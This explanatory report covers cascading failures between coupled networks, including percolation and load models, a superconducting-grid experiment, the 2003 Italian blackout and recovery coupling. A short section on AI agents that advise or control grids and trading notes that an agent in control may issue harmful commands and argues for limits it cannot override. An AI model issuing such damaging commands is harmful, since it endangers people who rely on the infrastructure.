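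*Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (Son, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2011) came close to the opposite conclusion. In its model, two lattices share the same nodes but each lacks a different random set of links, and a node works only if it is connected in both. The collapse is gradual, and even slightly less steep than in a single lattice. Near the threshold, the working share varies as *p* − *p_c* to the power 0.172 instead of 0.139, and a higher exponent means a gentler fall. The paper also confirms that randomly wired pairs collapse abruptly.

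Both results are correct, and they differ because the two models place partners at different distances. In the model of Son and colleagues, a failure in one lattice affects the same spot in the other, where there is often damage already, while in the model of Bashan and colleagues it affects a random spot, usually in a healthy area.

*Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (2012) covers the range between these cases by setting a maximum length for dependency links. When the maximum is zero, the pair behaves like a single lattice. In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how collapse changes with link length. It is gradual when the links are short. At intermediate lengths, a damaged patch forms by chance and spreads across the whole system. With very long links, failures appear all over the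 system at once.

The pair is weakest when its dependency links are of intermediate length, about the size of the holes that the initial damage leaves. Failures at the edge of a hole then disable nodes just beyond it, so the hole grows. Shorter links mostly affect nodes that have already failed, and longer links affect nodes too far from the hole to help it grow.

A phone mast usually draws power from a nearby substation, which is a short dependency, while a control centre that serves a whole region creates long ones. Real sectors contain both, so neither the claim that any coupling is dangerous nor the claim that it is harmless applies directly.

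### Overlapping links and well-placed hubs

Unlike in the basic model, the wiring of real coupled networks is also often related. Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, separated the links that both networks share from those that only one has. If two nodes are neighbours in both networks, either one can connect the other to the mutual giant component in both at once. A pair of networks held together mainly by shared links therefore collapses gradually, while one held together mainly by unshared links collapses abruptly. Radicchi checked this by taking two identical copies of a network and shuffling the partners in one of them. The collapse was gradual with little shuffling and became abrupt with enough of it.

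He then applied the method to real data. Networks of human proteins and of a small worm's nerve cells collapsed gradually, although fewer than 10% of the links were shared in five of the six pairs. The position of the shared links mattered more than their number. Pairs made from the US domestic routes of Delta, American and United collapsed abruptly, but the drop was smaller than in random networks because the major airports were connected to one another in both airlines' networks. The airline test assumes that an airport works only if both airlines connect it. In practice, one airline can often replace another, so the result describes how the routes are connected and is not evidence that the airlines are fragile.

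In *Avoiding catastrophic failure in correlated network of networks*, Reis, Hu and colleagues (2014) studied which nodes carry the links between two scale-free networks. A node can have several such links and fails if it loses all of them. The pair is robust if hubs carry most of these links and the links join hubs to hubs, or if hubs carry very few of them and so are shielded from the other network's failures. It is fragile between these two arrangements, where hubs depend on poorly connected nodes. In *Correlated network of networks enhances robustness against catastrophic failures*, Min and Zheng (2017) likewise found that the abrupt collapse can disappear if hubs carry most of the links and connect to other hubs.

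Reis and colleagues tested the idea on brain scans of people at rest and people doing two tasks at once. In both cases, the links between brain networks mostly connected hubs to hubs, within the range their theory predicts is stable. They suggest this helps explain why natural systems rarely collapse as the random model predicts. However, brains have had a long time to evolve this arrangement, and the study did not test power grids or phone networks.

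### Nodes that can support themselves

*Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the rule that only the giant component works. In its model, a randomly chosen share *ρ* of the nodes in each network is *reinforced*, for example with a generator, and any connected group with at least one reinforced node keeps working after it is cut off from the rest. A reinforced node still stops working if it depends on a partner that has failed.

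For two fully coupled random networks that each lose a share 1 − *p* of their nodes, the working share satisfies

√*S* = *p*(1 − (1 − *ρ*)*e*^(−*kS*)).

Each value of *S* corresponds to one value of *p*. The collapse is abrupt only if *p*, plotted against *S*, has a turning point. With *u* written for *kS*, that requires

(1 − *ρ*)(1 + 2*u*)*e*^(−*u*) = 1.

The factor (1 + 2*u*)*e*^(−*u*) has a maximum of 1.213, at *u* = 1/2. The equation therefore has no solution if 1 − *ρ* is below 1/1.213, which means *ρ* is above 0.1756. The average degree affects only the scale of *u*, so reinforcing about 18% of nodes removes the jump for any two random networks of this type with equal average degrees.

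Yuan and colleagues call 0.1756 (17.56%) a universal upper bound, but for other types of network it applies only if nodes have many links on average. Sparse networks in which every node has the same number of links need more than 18%, and some sparse networks with a power-law spread of links can need about 28%. Partial dependence lowers the requirement, which for random networks with *k* = 4 falls to 7% at *q* = 0.8 and about 0.5% at *q* = 0.6. Adding networks raises it, to 35% for three fully dependent networks and 47% for four.

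The decline can still be steep after the jump is removed. With *k* = 4, full coupling and 18% of nodes reinforced, 27% of nodes still work when each network has lost 28% of its nodes, but only 8% do when each has lost 30%. To an operator, this would look much like a sudden collapse, although without reinforcement the pair would have failed at 22%. The rule is also optimistic, because a single reinforced node keeps its whole group running, however large, while a real generator has limited output and fuel.

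The paper includes one test on a map of the US power grid. Yuan and colleagues coupled the grid to artificial networks because they lacked data on the networks it really interacts with. When the artificial network was scale-free and *q* = 0.65, reinforcing about 2% of nodes was enough to remove the jump. Like the basic model, the test does not include overloads.

### A laboratory test with superconductors

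Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) tested the theory's main prediction in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, before the measurements of the slow phase described earlier. They used the same kind of sample, two indium-oxide grids coupled only by heat. Each grid had 31 strips in each direction, and a film of aluminium oxide 100 to 150 nanometres thick separated the grids. The researchers slowly warmed and cooled the sample and measured each grid's electrical resistance.

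When only one grid carried current at a time, each lost its superconductivity gradually, at its own temperature. When both carried the same current, and it was above about 15 millionths of an ampere, they lost it together and abruptly. Heat from a failed segment can make the segment directly above or below it fail. Current in the second grid then takes other routes and can overload segments elsewhere, which heat the first grid.

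A larger current produces more heat, so the current acts as the coupling strength. With weak currents the grids changed gradually and almost independently, while with strong currents they changed abruptly and together, consistent with the calculation by Parshani and colleagues. Recovery was harder than the theory of damage alone would suggest, because each grid kept the other warm. After both had switched, they became superconducting again only at a lower temperature than the one at which they had failed.

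The experiment is good evidence that coupling alone can make two gradual changes abrupt, since the same grids behaved differently with and without it. It does not show how strongly a power grid and a phone network are coupled, or whether that coupling is above the critical value. The experiment's warm segments also recover by themselves when they cool, unlike a burnt-out transformer, which needs a repair crew.

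Yadid and colleagues have since simulated larger grids with a model calibrated to this experiment, varying how far the heat travels. They found the same three types of collapse as in the lattice models. In those models, however, a dependency link has the same effect whatever its length, whereas heat that travels further spreads more thinly, so each distant segment receives less of it. When they warmed two coupled grids in the simulation, the grids stayed superconducting up to a slightly higher temperature with long-range heating than with local heating. They claim this effect only for the setup they studied. In real networks, if a distant failure slightly reduces service at many nodes instead of stopping a few outright, long-range coupling may do less harm than the lattice models predict.

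## When links between networks prevent large failures

In the connectivity model, a dependency link can only do harm, because a node gains nothing from a working partner. Real links between networks usually exist because they are useful. A line to a neighbouring grid brings in power during a shortage, and a control network lets operators cut demand before an overloaded line trips. In models that include this relief or control, more links often mean fewer large failures. These models are the main challenge to the theory of sudden collapse. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by Buldyrev and Havlin, who helped develop that theory, presents its models as demonstrations of possible behaviour and leaves precise predictions for particular systems to engineers.

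### Sharing load: the sandpile model

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses the sandpile model to study links that carry load from one network to another. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced the model in the 1980s, and researchers have since applied it to earthquakes, forest fires and blackouts. Grains of sand represent load, and a node's capacity equals its number of links. The simulation repeats these steps:

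1. A grain lands on a random node.
2. If the node now holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sheds one grain along each link. A node with three links can therefore hold two grains, and topples when a third arrives.
3. Neighbours that reach their own capacity topple in turn. Each moving grain has a small chance of disappearing (1% in the main simulations), which keeps the networks from filling up.
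4. When no node is at capacity, the cascade is over and the next grain lands.

A toppled node is empty but still works, unlike a failed node in the connectivity model.

Over many cascades, a node with three links is equally likely to hold zero, one or two grains, so an arriving grain topples it one time in three. A toppling node sends out three grains, so it causes one further toppling on average, a branching factor of one. Most cascades stop early, but a few spread through almost the whole network.

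The main simulations joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network, and a share *p* of the nodes also had a link to the other network. Raising *p* from 0.0005 (one link between the networks) to 0.075 (about 150 links) cut one network's chance of a large cascade (more than 1,000 topplings) by about 70%.

The links help because they divert load into the other network, which usually absorbs it. With the links, a toppling causes an average of 1 − *p*/4 further topplings in its own network and *p*/4 in the other. At *p* = 0.075 the first number is 0.981. This reduction compounds, so after 100 rounds a cascade confined to one network would on average have shrunk to about 15% of its original strength.

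With more links than this, the diverted load comes back more often and the chance of a large cascade rises again. Each new link also adds capacity to the nodes at its ends, so the networks hold more load that a cascade can release.

The extra capacity also enlarges the biggest cascades across the two networks combined, so a network that adds links for its own safety can make the whole system's worst failure worse. The increase was fairly small, about as large as the capacity the new links had added. When Brummitt and colleagues turned existing internal links into links between the networks, leaving total capacity unchanged, the biggest system-wide cascades hardly grew. The same researchers also found, in *Sandpile Cascades on Interacting Tree-Like Networks*, that cascades large in both networks at once are more common with a few links than with none.

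The best number of links depends on what a network's operator wants to avoid.

| Operator's aim | Best share of linked nodes |
|---|---|
| Fewest small cascades (up to about 50 topplings) | 0 |
| Fewest medium cascades (100 to 150) | 0 or 1 |
| Fewest large cascades, with an equal neighbour | about 0.075 |
| Fewest large cascades, with a higher-capacity neighbour | about 0.05 |
| Fewest large cascades, with a lower-capacity neighbour | about 0.3 |

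The last two rows come from a network with three internal links per node joined to one with four. Both operators want some links between the networks, but they cannot both have the number they prefer.

The researchers also ran the model on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. They tested the grids with no connecting lines, the actual eight, and 16, and more lines again made the largest cascades in a single grid smaller. They could not look for the best number because they had no principled way to add many more lines to a real map. The model also moves load like grains of sand, which do not follow the laws of electric current, so a grid's owner cannot use it to decide how many lines to build.

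### How relief can turn into joint collapse

A simpler model of overloads, which can be solved by hand, has the same trade-off. *Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (Scala, De Sanctis Lucentini and colleagues, 2015) describes two networks that carry substitutes, such as gas and electricity for heating. When a line fails, a fixed part of its load moves to the other network, and the remaining lines in its own network share the rest equally.

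Take one network alone, with line capacities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the same initial load *l* on every line. Once a share *f* of the lines has failed, each remaining line carries *l*/(1 − *f*), and every line with less capacity than that fails too. The cascade therefore stops when *f* = *l*/(1 − *f*), or

*l* = *f*(1 − *f*).

The right side is at most 1/4, so a network with a load above 0.25 per line has no working state. It collapses abruptly after about half its lines have failed.

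When each network passes 30% of the load from its failed lines to the other, the equations of Scala and colleagues give these results for two pairs of loads.

| Load per line in A and B | No coupling | 30% of lost load passes across |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 and 0.10 | A collapses, B loses 11% of its lines | A loses 38%, B loses 15% |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | A collapses, B loses 28% of its lines | Both collapse |

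In the first case, B has enough spare capacity to keep A from failing, with little harm to itself. In the second, A fails anyway and its load brings down B, which would have survived alone. Scala and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Stronger coupling widens the range of loads at which both networks survive and the range at which both fail, and makes it rarer for only one to fail. If the two carry equal loads, coupling makes no difference, because each sheds as much load as it receives.

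Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2017) found a similar result for random damage in *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model*. Two such networks generally withstand the most damage at an intermediate coupling. The final collapse is always abrupt, though smaller drops sometimes come first and could serve as a warning. As a real example of load crossing between networks, they cite Beijing in July 2012, when heavy rain closed a metro line and about 100 bus routes had to detour, skip stops or stop running.

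A neighbouring network also cannot provide relief when the same failure affects it. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, studied European internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. They withdrew test routes from some sites to see where the traffic would go. Most of it moved to the nearest other sites, which often draw power from the same grid. In scenarios where a blackout hit four metropolitan areas at once, 7% to 40% of the monitored addresses in each area first moved to another of the four.

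### The Polish grid comparison

Some links carry measurements and commands instead of load. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) studied such links in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, comparing the connectivity model with more detailed simulations of the same system. They used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. For the communication network, they copied the grid's layout and rewired 10% of the links at random. They connected a share *q* of the grid's nodes to their counterparts in the communication network.

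The three detailed models calculate how power reroutes after a failure and which overloaded lines trip. Every simulated minute, a control centre collects measurements from all the grid nodes it can reach, calculates the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve the overloads, and sends the commands. Nodes it can't reach rely on their own automatic controls. The models differ in how failure passes between the networks.

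- In the *Ideal* model, communication nodes have reliable batteries and keep working through any power failure.
- In the *Intermediate* model, a communication node can fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power. If half the demand at a substation is gone, the chance is 50%. The substation then carries on without central control.
- The *Vulnerable* model adds one rule to the Intermediate one: when a communication node fails, the generators and demand at its grid node shut down too.

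Korkali and colleagues disabled 5% of the grid's nodes at random, 1,000 times for each setting, and counted how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand. In the Ideal and Intermediate models, this happened steadily more often as *q* rose, and the grid did best with every node coupled. In the Vulnerable and connectivity models, more coupling made the grid less robust, and it did best with no coupling.

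Unlike the sandpile model, none of the four had a best value between the extremes. This is probably because control links carry information, so adding them does not add load for a cascade to release.

Full coupling in the Intermediate model also helped in all four artificial layouts that the researchers made by rearranging the Polish grid. In an earlier version of the study (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), coupling in the Vulnerable model only slightly reduced the average amount of demand served.

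Korkali and colleagues call the Vulnerable case unrealistic, because engineers design grids so that losing communication does not shut down power at once. Their own models optimistically assume that the control centre always has accurate measurements and chooses the best available action. The simulations therefore test what happens when control is missing, but not the effects of bad data or poor decisions.

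### What happens when the helper fails

The Intermediate and Vulnerable models differ only in what a substation does after losing its communication node. More coupling helps if the substation keeps running under local control and does harm if it shuts down. The same condition explains the disagreement with the connectivity model. Coupling tends to help when a system can keep running without the other network's support, and can do harm when losing that support stops the system. Only the second case is strictly a dependency link.

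A rough calculation shows how much help is needed to justify such a link. Suppose that in an emergency, central control saves a share *b* of a node's demand if it works, and costs a share *d* if it fails. If *h* is the chance that it fails during the emergency, the link is worth having when

(1 − *h*)*b* > *hd*.

If *d* is zero, any help is a gain. If control saves 10% of demand and its failure loses all demand, the link does more harm than good when control fails in more than about 9% of emergencies. This calculation leaves out further cascades, which would increase both the benefit and the harm. It also requires the failure rate during emergencies, which is usually higher than the everyday rate because a blackout can cut off the control network's own power.

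Batteries, generators and giving the control network priority when power is short all lower *h*. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, simulated the harsh case in which a grid node fails as soon as it loses control. Ordinary cuts in demand could not save the grid if more than 10% of the network failed, because the cuts also removed power from communication nodes that controlled the generators. A second policy let the nodes that could not be saved fail and kept every remaining communication node powered, which stopped the cascade in one stage. The communication network in the first simulation used only a ten-thousandth of total demand, so keeping it running takes very little power.

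Even in the connectivity model, a few well-placed backups make a large difference. *Towards designing robust coupled networks* (Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues, 2011) used a map of Italy's power grid and its communication system, with 310 power nodes and 39 communication servers. Giving independent power to the four servers that lay on the largest number of shortest paths made the two networks markedly more robust. The paper also considered two random networks with four links per node and initial damage in only one of them. Backing up a randomly chosen 40% or so of the nodes made the collapse gradual. Backing up about 10% was enough if those were the best-connected nodes.

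Backup power lasts only as long as its fuel, and the industry standard for data centres is 12 hours' worth. In April 2025, the grid took 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Shreedhar and colleagues point out that a Spanish data centre with only the standard amount of fuel and no deliveries would have gone offline four hours before the grid returned. In four of the eight major grid failures they studied, some customers had no power for more than 12 hours.

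The other quantity, *d*, depends on what equipment does when it stops receiving commands. Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid*, simulated this on a 310-node model of the Italian grid. Generators kept their automatic speed control, and relays still disconnected overloaded lines, so many nodes survived without communication. Losing communication could still make failures worse. In one case, the failure of ten power nodes cut demand by 6% with full communication and by 23% with partial communication. The same number of disconnected nodes did more harm when adjacent than when scattered, because a large area that goes out of balance loses more power.

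They then compared having disconnected nodes hold their last setting with having them switch everything off. Holding was better in most cases, by an average of 7% of demand, but switching off was better in some, by an average of 8%, and more often as the damage grew. An area that holds its last setting after conditions have changed may become unstable, and the control centre then has to cut it off entirely. If the area switches off its generators and customers instead, its lines can still carry power to other places.

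Recent work finds small cascades when the networks have redundancy. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) simulated four weather-related outages on a standard 118-node grid coupled to a communication network, and based the amount of damage on US outage records. The outages directly disabled between 68 and 158 components. Cascades affected another 18 to 25 and stopped within three steps. According to *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026), the model used in the simulation includes a state of reduced operation between working and failed. Results like these depend on the redundancy in the model, so they are better evidence that fallbacks help than that real networks have enough of them.

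### AI agents that advise and AI agents that control

None of these simulations includes an AI agent, so applying them to one is an inference. An agent that advises a grid dispatcher resembles the control network in the Ideal and Intermediate models. If it fails, the dispatcher has less help but can work as before. An agent that operates switches or generators resembles the control network in the Vulnerable model if the equipment stops whenever the agent does. If the equipment returns to local automatic control, losing the agent may do little harm. When an agent is in control, what the equipment does after the agent fails therefore matters more than how often the agent fails, provided that this fallback has worked in a realistic test.

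Advice can also become a dependency over time. Suppose a haulage company uses an agent to recommend routes and later dismisses its human planners. The agent still only recommends routes, but if it fails, nobody can take over and the lorries stay in the depot. The company's coupling strength to the agent has therefore risen towards one, even though it still has a fallback on paper.

Choosing a default is no easier outside the power grid. A trading agent that loses its connection can leave its orders in the market or cancel them. Leaving them lets others keep trading against them during a brief interruption, but the orders may execute at outdated prices if the market moves. Cancelling them avoids that risk but makes it harder for others to trade, perhaps when they most need to. As on the simulated Italian grid, the better choice depends on how large the disturbance is.

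An agent can also give a harmful command while it is still connected, and neither batteries nor a default for lost connections protects against that. A dispatcher who receives bad advice has a chance to reject it, but equipment under an agent's direct control needs limits that the agent cannot override, such as a relay that disconnects an overloaded line regardless of the agent's commands.

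## The Italian blackout of 2003 and the dependence of repair on other networks

Early on Sunday 28 September 2003, almost all of Italy lost its electricity. Investigators at the time found that the grid collapsed within minutes for electrical reasons. The communications failures they recorded came hours later, when engineers needed the communication lines to restore power. This differs from the cascade that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled with the blackout in mind, in which two networks bring each other down, but researchers still often use the blackout as a real example of such a cascade.

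### From one tree to a national blackout

The fullest account is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe. The committee included engineers from the five countries involved and four others.

At 03:00 Italy was importing about 6,950 MW, a quarter of its load, because foreign power cost less than its own. About half came from Switzerland. Some 3,500 MW of the load ran pumps that lifted water into reservoirs to generate hydroelectric power later.

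| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | Current jumps to a tree from the Lukmanier line in Switzerland, and the line disconnects |
| 03:08 | Operators try to reconnect it by hand and fail |
| 03:11 | The Swiss coordination centre phones Rome and asks Italy to import 300 MW less |
| 03:21 | Italy completes the reduction |
| 03:25 | Current jumps to a tree from a second Swiss line, the San Bernardino, which also disconnects |
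| About 12 seconds later | The other main lines into Italy have disconnected too |
| 03:28 | The Italian grid collapses |

When the Lukmanier line failed, its power moved to other lines and loaded the San Bernardino line to about 110% of its capacity. An overloaded line heats up, lengthens and sags, and this one could carry the extra current for only about 15 minutes. The operators spent the first ten minutes on other measures, including trying to reconnect the Lukmanier. A safety device blocked the reconnection because the voltages at the two ends of the line were too far out of phase.

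The Swiss centre's checklist for this failure required the operator to phone Rome and ask for the pumps to stop, which Rome could have arranged in about five minutes. The operator, who was alone on shift and did not know about the 15-minute limit, asked only for the 300 MW. The two control centres disagree about whether he mentioned the failed line, and neither gave the committee a recording of the call.

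UCTE named four root causes. It called two decisive, the failure to reconnect the first line and the lack of urgency about the second line. The third was the electrical instability that developed as Italy separated from the rest of Europe. The fourth was insufficient tree-cutting, which UCTE considered only a possible cause. Heavy cross-border trade, which the network was not designed for, underlay all four.

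The committee also concluded that before the first failure the system met the usual safety rule that a grid must keep working after losing any single component. The Italian and French energy regulators disagreed. *Electric System vulnerabilities* (Stefanini, 2005), a study for the European Commission, quotes their finding that the Swiss operators had prepared badly and had broken the association's rules. *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003* (Johnson) suggests that operators also relied too much on computer-based decision support.

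Separation need not have caused a blackout. In May 1993 most of Italy lost its foreign connections with a deficit of 4,100 MW, and automatic equipment saved the grid by disconnecting pumps and customers. In 2003 the deficit was about 6,650 MW, and the voltage in the north had already collapsed during the separation. Power stations began to shut down to protect themselves, which removed another 7,530 MW and brought the total loss to roughly 14,200 MW. Automatic equipment disconnected about 10,900 MW of load, and higher output from the remaining generators and a slight fall in demand contributed about 1,400 MW. That left a shortfall of at least 1,900 MW, and the frequency kept falling from its normal 50 Hz until the remaining power stations disconnected at 47.5 Hz.

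### Eighteen hours to restore the power

Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers therefore depend on *black-start* units, which can start without the grid, and on units that have kept running by supplying only their own equipment. In Italy, attempts to keep thermal units running this way succeeded for eight of 31 units. Stefanini quotes the Italian regulator's finding that most of the first black-start units failed to start on their own.

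Power therefore spread mainly from the north, where the lines to neighbouring countries were live. Engineers reconnected the first of these at 03:46. Nearly all of northern Italy had power by 08:00, the centre by about 12:00, the rest of the mainland by 17:00 and Sicily by 21:40, a little over 18 hours after the collapse.

Communications failed during this work. At 06:31 a telecommunications outage cut Rome's control centre off from its data on the Florence and northern Rome areas until 13:17. From 08:50 the centre also lost its data on Naples for about three hours and on Palermo for more than four. The regulator found that the telecommunications systems used for remote switching had inadequate backup power, and that operators could not use them from 08:00 to 14:40. Engineers used satellite links instead and sent crews to operate switches by hand.

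It is unclear how much this delayed restoration. UCTE wrote that the loss of data from Florence and northern Rome "did not impact too much on the service restoration time", while Stefanini judged that communications failures made restoration take far longer. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because UCTE's remark covers only those areas. UCTE blamed slow progress between 08:00 and 12:00 on switching difficulties, mainly with remote control and especially in the south. Neither source estimated the delay in hours. The power stations that would not start also slowed restoration, as did dangerously high voltages on some lines and reservoirs that were not full because the blackout had interrupted pumping.

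Johnson reports that the blackout affected more than 56 million people in Italy and parts of Switzerland, trapped 30,000 on trains and stranded several hundred on underground railways. Hospitals switched to reserve generators. Some mobile phone masts lost power and others were overloaded as people tried to reach friends and family. Large parts of the internet went down when backup supplies failed or ran out. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) lists financial services among the sectors affected but gives no figures. The blackout began before dawn on a Sunday, so it probably disrupted banks less at first than a weekday failure would have.

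Johnson also says disruption lasted up to 48 hours for many users, but according to the grid operators' log, the last customer had power again after 18 hours and 12 minutes. The log is probably more reliable on the power supply itself, though some services may have taken longer to recover.

### Did communications failures bring down power stations?

Rosato and colleagues, citing a 2004 report by an Italian government working group on critical information infrastructure, wrote that partial communications failures hampered the system used to manage the grid, and so affected the restoration phase after the collapse. Buldyrev and colleagues cite them for a different sequence, in which the shutdown of power stations made nodes of an internet network fail, which in turn "caused further breakdown of power stations".

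The grid operators' report contains no sign of an earlier effect. It lists the owners' explanations of why 21 large thermal units shut down before the frequency fell to 47.5 Hz.

| Reported cause | Units | Capacity lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine protection | 6 | 714 |
| Low-frequency protection | 5 | 621 |
| Low-voltage protection | 1 | 405 |
| Exhaust gases too hot | 2 | 306 |
| Generator out of step with the grid | 1 | 163 |
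| Loss of the generator's magnetic field | 1 | 119 |
| Protection against apparent short circuits | 1 | 90 |
| Other | 4 | 782 |

None of these is a communications failure. The "other" group includes low oil pressure in a bearing, a bad valve seal, and low gas pressure in an industrial pipeline. The low gas pressure might have been a failure in another network, but UCTE does not say what caused it. The list is incomplete, because another 3,400 MW of the loss came from plants on lower-voltage grids, for which UCTE gives no individual causes. Small plants often disconnect automatically when the frequency drifts, which could explain their loss without a communications failure.

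The timing also makes a two-way cascade unlikely. A communication node would have had to lose power, drain any battery and disable a power station, all within two and a half minutes. The first telecommunications outage with a recorded time came three hours after the collapse. The relays that disconnected customers as the frequency fell were also hard-wired and needed no instructions from a control centre.

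Poor communication between the Swiss and Italian operators contributed to the blackout. The Swiss operator made an inadequate request, and the Italian control room had only limited data on the Swiss lines. A better conversation might have saved the grid, but sturdier telecommunications equipment would have made no difference at that stage because the telephone worked.

The loss of power disabled communications, and the loss of communications then hindered repair. Each network therefore depended on the other, but at different times and with different effects. The record does not show that failing communications shut down a power station, so the blackout is not evidence that real grids collapse in the way the 2010 model describes.

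### A simulation that runs one way

The simulation by Rosato and colleagues also leaves out the feedback. It joins a model of Italy's 380 kV grid, with 310 nodes and 361 lines, to a model of GARR, the internet network that links Italian universities and research institutes. The GARR model has 39 nodes and 58 links, and each node draws power from the nearest grid node that supplies customers.

1. The simulation removes one, two or three lines from the grid at random.
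2. It calculates how the power would flow over the remaining lines. If that would break their limits, it finds the smallest overall change in supply to customers that makes the flow possible.
3. It switches off every internet node whose grid node now delivers less than 75% of its usual power.
4. It sends data packets across what is left of the internet network and measures how long they take to arrive.

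Nothing that happens in step 4 affects the grid. In the researchers' comparison, small losses of power caused much larger losses of internet service. Grid losses averaged less than 1%, because rerouting and small cuts kept most customers supplied, but delivery times on the internet network rose sharply.

Part of this amplification comes from how the researchers scored the results. Whenever a power loss cut off even one internet node, they gave the entire network the delivery time of a heavily congested one. This can happen easily in a network of 39 nodes, and it raised the averages a great deal. The simulation also ignores backup power, although the paper notes that routers often have generators that last for hours. The researchers had no real data on which to base the 75% threshold, and they describe their work as a method, "far from being a quantitative assessment".

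Buldyrev and colleagues called the internet network in their Italian example a supervisory control system, which operators use to run the grid. But the network in the paper they cite is GARR, which serves researchers. Their well-known map of Italy shows the loss of one power station spreading back and forth between two networks. It applies their model's rules to Italian locations and does not reconstruct what happened on the night of the blackout.

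### Recovery coupling

*Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (Danziger and Barabási, 2020) describes *recovery coupling*, in which one network can run without another but needs it for repairs. This fits the Italian record better. A flooded road does not cut off electricity, but it can stop a crew from reaching a broken power line.

Their model starts with one network. Let *f* be the share of its nodes that have failed, *d* the rate at which working nodes fail, and *r* the rate at which crews repair failed ones. The share of failed nodes then changes at the rate

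*d*(1 − *f*) − *rf*,

and it settles where the two terms are equal, at

*f* = 1 / (1 + *r*/*d*).

If *r* is constant, twice as many faults lead to twice as many repairs per hour, and the average repair takes as long as before. Danziger and Barabási call this *elastic* recovery, by analogy with a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched.

To add the second network, they let the repair rate depend on *y*, the share of nodes in the supporting network that are working near the fault:

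*r* = *r*₀(1 − *α*(1 − *y*)).

Here *r*₀ is the normal repair rate, and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how much repairs depend on the other network. If 40% of the supporting nodes near a fault still work and *α* is 1, a repair that normally takes four hours takes ten. If *α* is 0.5, the same repair takes a little under six.

Scattered faults hardly slow repairs, because a power line and the road to it seldom fail at the same time. A storm can damage both in the same place. In the extreme case, two networks with equal damage each need the other for repairs. To estimate how much support is left, the model uses *s*(*f*), the chance that a link leads into the giant component, which in random networks equals the giant component's share of all nodes. The share of failed nodes then settles where

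*f* = 1 / (1 + (*r*₀/*d*)(1 − *α*(1 − *s*(*f*)))).

For random networks with an average of four links per node and complete dependence (*α* = 1), the equation gives these results.

| Normal repair rate divided by failure rate | Failed nodes without coupling | Failed nodes with coupling | Damage beyond which the pair cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 21% | 71% |
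| 3 | 25% | 37% | 65% |
| 2.4 | 29% | 100% | Any |

In the first row, coupling makes almost no difference to everyday service. But if a disaster disables more than 73% of nodes in both networks, faults accumulate faster than crews can repair them, until nothing works. Danziger and Barabási compare this to a catch-22 because neither network can recover before the other does.

This trap occurs only when each network's repair depends almost completely on the other network. At the repair rate in the first row, it disappears if crews can work at more than about 3% of their normal pace while the other network is down. In the third row, the threshold is about 11%. Even a slow fallback, such as a satellite phone or a hand-operated switch, can therefore allow a long recovery where there would otherwise be none.

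### Evidence from American power cuts

To test the idea, Danziger and Barabási built software that collected data from the live outage maps of US electricity companies. In 2019 it recorded the place, time and duration of more than five million outages. For most companies, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95% of the time.

The proportion did not hold in large events, such as a windstorm in July 2019 that caused over 55,000 outages in the northern Midwest. Repairs fell further behind as these events went on, and the large events all followed a similar curve when plotted together. The model reproduced the curve's shape with *α* set to 1 but not with lower values.

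A shortage of crews could also slow repairs after a storm, but the number of repairs per hour should then level off once every crew is busy. With recovery coupling, it can fall as more nodes fail. In the example with four links per node and *α* = 1, repairs per hour peak when about 40% of nodes have failed and drop to less than a third of that peak at 70%.

Tropical Depression Imelda, which flooded roads around Houston in September 2019, allowed a more direct comparison. More than 30 km from the flooded roads, crews fixed over 95% of outages within ten hours, about as quickly as before the storm. Within 5 km, 40% of outages remained after ten hours, and the number of repairs fell as damage increased. A general shortage of crews should have slowed repairs across the area, so the researchers attribute the difference to the flooded roads.

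The comparison has a weakness, since floodwater can also damage electrical equipment or make it unsafe to approach. Some outages near flooded roads may have been harder to fix even for a crew already there. Delays were minor in downtown Houston but severe in the city's northeast and in Beaumont, perhaps because central Houston has more alternative routes.

Two networks can each depend on the other for repair. After Hurricane Sandy struck the northeastern United States in 2012, flooded roads kept crews from restoring power, and some of those roads had to be drained with electric pumps. Danziger and Barabási cite a study that counted at least 85 cases in which one system's recovery after Sandy depended on another. They found much less evidence for cascades like those in the 2010 model, and they note that communications and transport failures rarely cause power cuts.

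### Why Italy could restart

Recovery coupling explains the order of events in Italy. Backup supplies kept much of the communications equipment running through the collapse, but they ran out while engineers still needed the equipment, in some cases after about two hours, according to Stefanini. The grid collapsed in less than three minutes, so in a model where every node stops as soon as its partner does, two-hour batteries would have prevented the whole cascade. The repairs took 18 hours, far longer than those batteries could last.

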